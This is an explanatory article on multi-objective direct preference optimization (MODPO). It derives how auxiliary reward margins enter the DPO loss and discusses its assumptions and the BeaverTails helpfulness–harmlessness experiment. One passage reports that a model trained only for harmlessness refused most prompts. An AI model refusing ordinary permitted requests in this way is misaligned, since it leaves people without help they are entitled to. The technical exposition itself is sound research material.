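# Adding auxiliary reward margins to the DPO loss for multi-objective alignment

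## Preference data, reward models and direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a human or machine judge has marked the better response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model by trial and error to earn high scores. DPO skips both steps and learns from the pairs with an ordinary classification loss.

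A dataset of such pairs usually records only which answer people liked more overall. Developers tend to care about other things as well, such as safety, factual accuracy or length, and an overall preference can miss these or conflict with them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted the features that explain people's votes on LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. They found that users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Similarly, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) fits a regression of annotators' overall scores on the errors they had marked, and finds that factuality and inconsistency errors carry much less weight than other errors.

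One remedy is to leave the preference dataset unchanged and add the other concerns to the loss. For each pair, the developer scores both responses on, for example, safety, multiplies the difference by a weight and subtracts the result, called the margin, inside the DPO loss. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) derived the margin's exact form in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* and named the method multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). Their derivation reuses almost every step of DPO's.

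### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the loser). To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about where the labels come from. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

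$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance, and a difference of 4 gives it a 98% chance. So labels are noisy by assumption, and at a difference of 2 the worse response is preferred in about one comparison in eight.

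In the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 7 and 5 produce the same 88% as rewards of 2 and 0. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the model as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This loss is small when the model gives winners clearly higher rewards than losers.

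### The penalised objective and its optimum

The second stage of RLHF trains the language model against that reward. Seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the language model is called the policy and written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The aim is a policy with high expected reward that stays close to this starting point:

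$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. Zhou and colleagues regard this constraint as crucial, both for keeping the model's output varied and for preventing over-optimisation, in which optimising too strongly for the reward lowers the quality of the policy's text.

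This problem has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, the quantity to maximise is the policy's average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Folding the reward into the logarithm turns this into the average of $-\beta\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one over all responses. Call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy, minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled denominator. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

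$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, the reference model produces A 20% of the time, and A's reward is higher by 2. With β = 1, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the optimal policy gives A 65% of the time. With β = 0.5, it gives A 93% of the time. With β = 4, the penalty is heavy, and A reaches only 29% despite its higher reward.

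Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by sampling texts, scoring them and making small updates to the model.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, one can ask for which reward a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

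$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stand for the probabilities that the two models give to the response $y$. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ contains $x$ and no $y$, so it is the same number for both responses, and subtraction removes it. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference in terms of two language models, with no reward model in it. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

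$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The average is over the preference pairs. The number inside the logistic function is the logit, which will later include a margin.

Each of the two terms in the logit is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely, and negative if less likely. In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy raised A from 20% to 65% and cut B from 80% to 35%. The implicit rewards are then about 1.18 and −0.82, and they differ by 2, as the original rewards did.

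A gradient step on a single pair raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, both in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the logit. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $u = 0$ and $\sigma(-u) = 0.5$ for every pair. This factor falls to 0.12 when the winner's implicit reward is ahead by 2, and rises to 0.88 when it is behind by 2. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

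The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows, so it never reaches a minimum. With enough data, contrary labels on similar pairs limit the gap. If the worse response wins one time in eight, for example, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2. This limit is weaker in small datasets. The labels also don't record how much better the preferred response is, and, as Lambert points out, standard DPO gives narrow and overwhelming wins equal weight. Because the loss constrains only the gap, the probabilities of both responses can fall during training, provided that the rejected response's probability falls further.

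DPO is much lighter to run than classic RLHF, which keeps four models in memory at once (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). DPO needs two, the policy and the reference model. The survey also lists drawbacks of DPO, including sensitivity to noisy labels and poor performance on prompts unlike those in its training data.

### What the pairs leave undetermined

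The implicit rewards in the example, 1.18 and −0.82, differ by 2, but nothing in them reveals whether the original rewards were 2 and 0 or 5 and 3. This is a general fact about preference data. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities, since $f(x)$ cancels within a pair. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies both the weight of every response and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Every class of equivalent rewards contains one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a reward written in terms of a policy can represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows.

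Comparing implicit rewards across different prompts is meaningless, because each prompt has its own unknown offset. Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change the preference probabilities or the optimal policy, but spreading the scores out changes both. For example, doubling the scores turns a difference of 2 into 4 and raises the preference probability from 88% to 98%.

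### Several objectives

Suppose now that there are $n$ rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and so on. The standard way to combine them is a weighted sum. A weight vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, in bold type to keep it apart from the subscript in $y_w$, gives the importance of each objective. Its entries are not negative and sum to one. The combined reward is

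$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two responses. For example, on a prompt about a hazardous subject, answer A might beat answer B by 2 on helpfulness and lose to it by 3 on harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A leads by 1.0. With equal weights of 0.5, B leads by 0.5. The two tie when the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

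No single weight vector is correct, so researchers study the whole range of trade-offs between objectives. The Pareto front is the set of models for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The models at its far ends may be of little use. In the experiments in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model with harmlessness as its only reward refused to answer most prompts, so it scored highest on harmlessness and lowest on helpfulness.

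Nobody observes the true Pareto front directly, since better data or a better training procedure could always push it outward, as Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Rewarded soups*. In practice, experimenters compare the sets of models that different methods produce under the same conditions. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also explains that a weighted sum can find only the points on the convex parts of a front.

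Multi-objective RLHF puts the combined reward into the penalised objective and otherwise proceeds as before. The reward models need training only once, but the policy needs another full run of reinforcement learning for each new weight vector. This is because the optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}/\beta)$, which depends on the weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that when the penalty is weak, a policy trained for one weighting concentrates on the responses that are best under it, so reusing that policy is suboptimal under any weighting that favours different responses.

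Rame and colleagues observe that small changes in the objectives' weights can shift the solution considerably, so a coarse grid of weights is risky, and a developer who wants to serve every preference needs practically one network for each. With weights in steps of 0.2, there are 6 weight vectors for two objectives, 21 for three and 56 for four. In a small experiment on a safety task, Zhou and colleagues measured 13.8 GPU hours for each model they trained with multi-objective RLHF, so their sweep of six weightings comes to about 83 GPU hours.

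DPO would remove the reinforcement learning from each run if the developer had preference pairs labelled according to the combined reward, but datasets rarely have such labels. Annotators compare responses on one objective at a time, or on overall quality, and developers won't have them relabel the pairs for every weight vector. We call the objective behind the available labels the labelled objective, write its reward as $r_k$, and call the rewards for the other objectives auxiliary rewards. The labels then follow the Bradley–Terry model for $r_k$ alone, so plain DPO on these pairs leads to the optimal policy for $r_k$, whatever weights the developer intended.

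## How MODPO turns a weighted sum of rewards into a margin

MODPO aims to find the optimal policy for the whole weighted sum of rewards, although the preference labels cover only one objective. To derive the loss, we start from the policy the developer wants and work out which labels we would see if that policy were optimal for that sum.

### Deriving the loss

Let $\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}$ be the optimal policy for the weighted reward. Rearranging its formula, as DPO does for a single reward, gives

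$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In DPO, the left-hand side is the reward behind the labels, so it can go straight into the Bradley–Terry model. Here it is the weighted sum, whereas the labels depend on $r_k$ alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the sum into $w_k r_k$ and the rest, $\mathbf{w}_{-k}^\top\mathbf{r}_{-k}$, where the subscript $-k$ means every entry except the $k$-th. Solving for the labelled objective's reward gives

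$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \mathbf{w}_{-k}^\top\mathbf{r}_{-k}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)\Big]$$

This step requires $w_k$ to be greater than zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO. Writing $q(y)$ for the rest of the bracket, the preference probability is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\frac{q(y_1) - q(y_2)}{w_k}\Big), \qquad q(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \mathbf{w}_{-k}^\top\mathbf{r}_{-k}(x,y)$$

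Two things in this formula are still unknown, the optimal policy and the true auxiliary rewards. The policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of the first, and learned reward models $\mathbf{r}_{\phi,-k}$ take the place of the second. Maximising the likelihood of the labels then gives the MODPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\Delta\hat r_\theta - m}{w_k}\Big)\Big], \qquad m = \mathbf{w}_{-k}^\top\big(\mathbf{r}_{\phi,-k}(x,y_w) - \mathbf{r}_{\phi,-k}(x,y_l)\big)$$

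Here $\Delta\hat r_\theta$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, exactly as in DPO, and $m$ is the margin. (Zhou and colleagues apply the word to $m/w_k$ in their formula and to $m$ in their code. The second usage is simpler.)

### The parts of the logit

With enough labels, the loss is lowest where the logit equals the log-odds of the labels, which under the Bradley–Terry model are the difference in $r_k$. Write that difference as $\Delta r_k$. Setting $(\Delta\hat r_\theta - m)/w_k = \Delta r_k$ and rearranging gives

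$$\Delta\hat r_\theta = w_k\,\Delta r_k + m$$

The right-hand side is the difference in weighted reward between the two responses, so the policy learns the implicit rewards the developer specified.

MODPO subtracts the margin $m$ because adding it would train the policy to score badly on the auxiliary rewards. If the winner is also the safer response, $m$ is positive, and the implicit reward difference has to exceed it before the logit turns positive. Training therefore separates the two responses more than DPO would. If the winner is less safe, $m$ is negative, so the logit can be positive even when the policy's implicit reward is higher for the loser, and training favors the winner less strongly than DPO would.

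MODPO divides by $w_k$ because the labels reflect $r_k$ itself, while the weighted sum contains $w_k r_k$. Subtracting the margin from the implicit reward difference leaves $w_k\,\Delta r_k$, and dividing by $w_k$ gives $\Delta r_k$. The logit therefore multiplies the log-ratios by $\beta/w_k$, where DPO uses $\beta$. If the two responses in every pair had equal auxiliary rewards, MODPO would be DPO with this larger penalty, since halving the reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$.

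When $w_k = 1$, all the other weights are zero, so the margin vanishes and the loss is the DPO loss. As $w_k$ approaches 0, the preference labels have less influence, and the policy approaches the optimum for the auxiliary rewards alone. In this limit, the loss on a single pair, multiplied by $w_k$, tends to $\max(0,\, m - \Delta\hat r_\theta)$, which is zero when the implicit reward difference exceeds the margin and grows linearly below it. The opposite label on the same pair contributes the mirror image of this loss, so the minimum is at the margin whichever label is more common.

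The formula is undefined at $w_k = 0$. For small $w_k$, the gradient on a badly ordered pair grows with $1/w_k$, so at $w_k = 0.1$ it can be ten times as large as in DPO. In their safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues avoided training at zero by using a language model trained for harmlessness as the auxiliary reward, since that model could itself serve as the policy for zero weight on helpfulness. Their training curves for MODPO and DPO showed similar accuracy on the training pairs, which suggests that the margin and the rescaling did not destabilise training in their setting.

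### A worked example

In the earlier example about a hazardous subject, answer A beats answer B by 2 on helpfulness and loses to it by 3 on harmlessness. We assume that the reference model gives each answer 50% of the time, that β = 1, and that both objectives have a weight of 0.5. Annotators label the pairs for helpfulness, and a reward model scores harmlessness.

With these weights, B's weighted reward is 0.5 higher than A's. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, so the optimal log-odds of A against B are −0.5, and the optimal policy gives A 38% of the time.

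For a pair in which A is the labelled winner, the margin is $0.5 \times (-3) = -1.5$. At the optimal policy the implicit reward difference is −0.5, so the logit is

$$\frac{-0.5 - (-1.5)}{0.5} = 2$$

This corresponds to 88%, the rate at which annotators prefer A. So a policy that usually gives B minimizes the MODPO loss, even though the labels usually favour A. Plain DPO on the same labels would produce a policy that gives A 88% of the time.

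The first training step already moves in the right direction. Before training, the implicit reward difference is 0, so the logit is 3 when A wins and −3 when B wins. The pairs that A wins (88%) each get a gradient weight of 0.05, and the pairs that B wins (12%) each get 0.95, so the total push towards B is nearly three times the push towards A.

The table shows the same example under other weights. In every row the logit at the optimum is 2 when A wins, because the labels don't change.

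| Weight on helpfulness | Margin when A wins | Optimal log-odds of A | How often the optimal policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.2 | −2.4 | −2.0 | 12% |

### Why subtracting a fixed function loses no generality

DPO loses no generality by writing rewards as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. One might worry that subtracting something from this expression rules out some rewards. Proposition 1 in the appendix of Zhou and colleagues settles the matter. For any fixed function $g(x,y)$, every class of equivalent rewards also has a member of the form

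$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - g(x,y)$$

The proof is short. Take any reward $r$, add $g$ to it, and let $\pi_{r+g}$ be the optimal policy for the sum. DPO's formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) + g(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{r+g}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Moving $g$ to the right and $\beta\log Z(x)$ to the left shows that $r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$ has the required form. This reward differs from $r$ by a term that depends only on the prompt, so the two are equivalent. MODPO is the case where $\beta/w_k$ replaces $\beta$ and $g$ is the weighted auxiliary reward divided by $w_k$.

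Because the function $g$ can be anything, the loss can fit the labels perfectly even when an auxiliary reward is wrong, since the policy shifts to compensate for the error. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the auxiliary rewards are right.

### Training in two stages

In the first stage, the developer trains auxiliary reward models on data about the other objectives or downloads existing ones. In the second stage, the developer chooses a weight vector and minimises the MODPO loss on the pairs for the labelled objective, then repeats this for every other weight vector of interest. As in multi-objective RLHF, the reward models need training only once, but each further policy takes only about as much compute as a DPO run. If no preference dataset exists, the developer can use pairs with random labels.

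The auxiliary rewards of the stored responses never change, so the developer can compute them once and keep them with the dataset, whereas multi-objective RLHF has to score new text throughout training.

In code, Zhou and colleagues add two lines to an ordinary DPO loss. The first subtracts the losing response's auxiliary rewards from the winning response's and takes the weighted sum of the differences, which is the margin. The second subtracts this margin from the implicit reward difference and divides the result by the labelled objective's weight. The final value goes into the same logistic loss that DPO uses.

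### What the equivalence assumes

Zhou and colleagues show that MODPO has the same optimal policies as multi-objective RLHF. For a trained model to match them, several conditions have to hold:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for $r_k$, at the scale that the weights assume.
- The auxiliary rewards are right in size and direction.
- The pairs cover the responses that the trained policy will produce.
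- The model class, meaning the set of policies that the network can express, contains the optimal policy.
- There are enough labels, including contrary ones, to pin down the label probabilities.

MODPO infers the size of $\Delta r_k$ from how consistent the labels are, so noisy labels can distort it. Suppose that annotators in the worked example are careless and prefer A only 73% of the time. MODPO then estimates A's lead in helpfulness as 1 instead of 2, and the policy gives A 27% of the time instead of 38%. This has the same effect as lowering the weight on helpfulness. Multi-objective RLHF has the same error if it trains its helpfulness model on these labels. The two methods give different results if the developer then rescales that model's scores, a step that MODPO does not have.

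Both methods also assume that a weighted sum of rewards fairly describes what people want. Zhou and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, but it does not affect whether the two methods give the same result.

### Coverage

Preference pairs determine only the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses compared. Suppose a third answer, C, appears in no pair. The policy could give C 90% of the time and split the rest between A and B in the ratio 38 to 62, and the loss would be as low as at the true optimum. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore require the comparisons for each prompt to form a connected graph, so that a chain of pairs links any two responses and agreement on pairs extends to the whole policy.

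A dataset with one pair per prompt links only two of the responses that a language model could write to each prompt. The effect of training on the other responses depends on how the network generalises from these pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how a DPO policy generalises outside its training data compared with an explicit reward model.

Reinforcement learning has a safeguard here, because if the policy starts to produce C, then C appears among its samples, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty measures the departure from the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, need global coverage to reach the optimal policy. This roughly means that the data must represent every response that any trained policy might favour. Online reinforcement learning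 needs only partial coverage. Song and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and measures the KL penalty on fresh samples.

Another weakness of MODPO is that its loss uses the auxiliary reward models only on the stored pairs, although they could score any text. If the two responses in every pair were equally safe, the margin would be zero and the safety reward would not affect the ranking, however large its weight. Multi-objective RLHF would still lower the probability of any unsafe text that the policy generated during training. A dataset collected to compare helpfulness may well contain few pairs that differ in safety.

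Kim, Yun and colleagues study preference learning from fixed data in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), using a simplified setting with a finite set of responses and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in given features. A coefficient $C$ measures how poorly the initial policy's samples cover the target policy, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the distance between the two policies. Any method that uses only pairs sampled from the initial policy needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach an error of ε in the policy's parameters.

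On-policy DPO, which samples and labels new pairs from the current policy in each round, needs about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying $C$ are 10,000 and about 5. The improvement comes from the data, because each round moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative.

These bounds hold up to constants, and the on-policy result assumes feedback that follows the true preference probabilities exactly. If another language model wrote the stored responses, as is common in public datasets, the relevant coverage is that model's. One could also run MODPO on-policy. The auxiliary rewards for new responses would be easy to compute, but the labelled objective would need a human or machine annotator in every round.

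### Model class

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. MODPO's Proposition 1 assumes this too, since it guarantees that a suitable policy exists whether or not a particular network can express it. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it cannot express every distribution.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted label probabilities are closest to the true ones. The measure of closeness is a KL divergence that weights each pair by how often annotators compared it. These weights make no difference if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise the trained policy depends on which comparisons are common in the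 dataset.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. This policy can make the first response more likely only by making the second, the best one, less likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is better by 1, so DPO raises θ until the first response's implicit reward exceeds the third's by 1. With β = 1, this happens at θ = 1, where the probabilities are 67%, 9% and 24%. The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.85.

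More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited labels and exact optimisation. Better coverage would not help either, because every response starts with a probability of one third. A dataset made up mostly of comparisons between the first and second responses would have moved θ in the right direction. Gopalan and colleagues point out that RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward, as it does for any model class, because it optimises the reward of the responses the policy produces.

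A policy with one parameter is an extreme case. For evidence from real models, they tested a modified loss called AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset for each response inside the logit. A penalty steers these offsets towards reward changes that would not alter the RLHF solution. Despite its name, AuxDPO uses no auxiliary rewards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. This fits their theory, but the offsets could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing mislabelled pairs.

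RLHF can also be limited by its model class, since its reward model may be unable to express the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO, assuming unlimited data and measuring each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
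| Policy can express the optimum | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot express the optimum | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than an online version of DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and worse when they froze most of the reward model.

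The case in which only the policy is unable to express its target may be the more common one. A reward model scores a finished text, but a policy has to choose each token (a word or part of a word) according to the rewards of all the texts that could follow, weighted by how likely the reference model is to generate them. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to have this problem than a reward model of the same size, which they say helps explain why developers often get acceptable results from small reward models.

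For the same reason, a policy can need more labels than a reward model. If the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, a reward model can reach an error of about $k\log d/n$ with $n$ pairs, while DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$ in a constructed example. But the estimator with the faster rate takes a lot of computation. The efficient alternative's error bound shrinks only with the square root of $n$, which is no better than DPO's rate at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies. The paper's experiments give more practical support. With between 1,000 and 9,000 training pairs from a safety dataset, an explicit reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit one, and the gap was larger with less data.

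MODPO falls between the two methods. It uses explicit reward models for the auxiliary objectives, so it keeps any advantage such models have in learning from limited data. It learns the labelled objective through the policy, as DPO does. But the policy has to represent the whole weighted sum of rewards, and where it can't, the compromise depends on the preference pairs in the dataset. If a developer collected those pairs to compare helpfulness, the compromise may not be good for safety.

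### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence of DPO and RLHF also requires the RLHF-optimal policy to give the preferred response in every labelled pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected response more strongly than the reward can offset. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, they found that it failed for 45.5% of pairs in a common preference dataset.

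The argument does not hold for labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Even according to the paper's own appendix, the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy prefers. To prove that the condition is necessary, the paper shows that raising the winner's probability above its RLHF-optimal value lowers the DPO loss. But the proof counts labels in only one direction for each pair, and with such labels the loss also falls when the condition holds. When opposite labels appear at the Bradley–Terry rate, the policy stops at the RLHF optimum whether or not the condition holds. The proof therefore describes the effect of one-sided labels in a finite dataset.

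The 45.5% figure can also be read more simply, as little more than the share of pairs in which the reference model assigned the winner a lower probability than the loser. A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the log-probabilities of two responses of different lengths can easily differ by tens. In this dataset the differences had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward shifted them by only 0.2 on average.

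Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin that is always positive and is larger when the reference model assigns the two responses low probability. It helped when the reference model was poor. After they deliberately trained the reference model on rejected responses from 20% of the data, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, compared with 17.2% for DPO. But Proposition 1 does not cover CPO's margin, because a difference between two rewards would change sign if the labels were swapped, and this margin stays positive. Such a margin would also work against MODPO's purpose, because the developer in the worked example wants a policy that usually gives B, even though annotators judging helpfulness usually choose A.

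## Helpfulness and harmlessness: the BeaverTails experiment

Zhou and colleagues first tested MODPO on the conflict between answering a question fully and refusing to help with something harmful. The auxiliary reward in this test is learned from preference pairs. The work dates from 2023 and appeared in August 2024 in the *Findings* of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### One set of answers, two sets of labels

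In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected red-team prompts, questions written to provoke harmful answers. They had Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA-7B, write several answers to each. More than 70 crowdworkers marked every answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm, so accurate instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful. In the harmlessness ranking, safe answers always come above unsafe ones.

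Both sets of labels are noisy. In the larger release of the dataset, crowdworkers agreed on 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard and workers erred independently, 62% agreement would mean each worker chose the consensus answer about 75% of the time, since $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 \approx 0.62$.

Zhou and colleagues used a subset of 10,000 pairs, with about 8,000 for training, 1,500 for development and 500 for testing. Each pair has a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label.

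These data suit MODPO well. More than half of the answers in BeaverTails are unsafe, so many pairs should differ in safety and therefore have a useful margin. The answers were also sampled from Alpaca-7B, which is both the reference model and the policy that training starts from.

### Six weightings, four of them with a margin

Zhou and colleagues used helpfulness labels for the preference pairs and a harmlessness reward for the margin. To get this reward, they first trained Alpaca with plain DPO on the harmlessness labels and then used the resulting model's implicit reward, which is equivalent to changing the reference model. The margin was $1-w$ times the difference in this reward between the preferred and rejected responses, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness.

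They set $w$ to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and ran the series with β at 0.1 and again at 0.5. The models at the two ends were trained with plain DPO, on harmlessness at $w = 0$ and on helpfulness at $w = 1$, so only the middle four weightings test the margin.

They compared MODPO with four other ways of combining the objectives:

| Method | Training for six weightings | When answering a prompt |
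|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Two DPO runs and four runs with a margin | Writes one answer |
| Multi-objective RLHF | Two reward models and six reinforcement learning runs | Writes one answer |
| Weighted-loss DPO | Two DPO runs and four runs on both sets of labels | Writes one answer |
| DPO soups | Two DPO runs, then weighted averages of the two models' parameters | Writes one answer |
| Best-of-n | Two reward models | Writes n answers and returns the one with the highest weighted reward |

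DPO soups adapt the rewarded soups of Rame and colleagues. Weighted-loss DPO and DPO soups have the same end points as MODPO, so MODPO can outperform them only in the middle of the front.

Weighted-loss DPO looks very similar to MODPO, because it also uses both objectives and a weight $w$, but it aims at a different policy. It adds the DPO loss on the helpfulness labels, multiplied by $w$, to the DPO loss on the harmlessness labels, multiplied by $1-w$. Suppose that a share $p_{\text{help}}$ of annotators finds answer A more helpful than B and a share $p_{\text{safe}}$ finds it safer. The combined loss on this pair is lowest where

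$$\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta) = w\,p_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{safe}}$$

Weighted-loss DPO thus averages probabilities, whereas MODPO averages rewards. In the earlier example, A leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 3 on harmlessness, so A's shares are 88% and 5%. With equal weights, weighted-loss DPO produces A 46% of the time, compared with 38% for MODPO. If A trailed by 10 on harmlessness, MODPO would produce it only 2% of the time, but weighted-loss DPO would still produce it 44% of the time. Because a share cannot fall below zero, weighted-loss DPO penalizes an extremely dangerous answer little more than a moderately dangerous one.

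### Labels from known reward models

Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment in two settings. In the synthetic setting, they replaced the human labels with labels from two public reward models, which the BeaverTails team had trained on the full dataset. They labeled the answer with the higher helpfulness score as more helpful, and did the same for harmlessness. The same two models then scored the answers of every trained policy.

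Because the true rewards are known here, the scores directly measure how well each method reaches its goal from preference labels, but not whether people would like the results. Ji and colleagues report that the helpfulness model matched the human label on 78% of held-out pairs and the harmlessness model on 74%.

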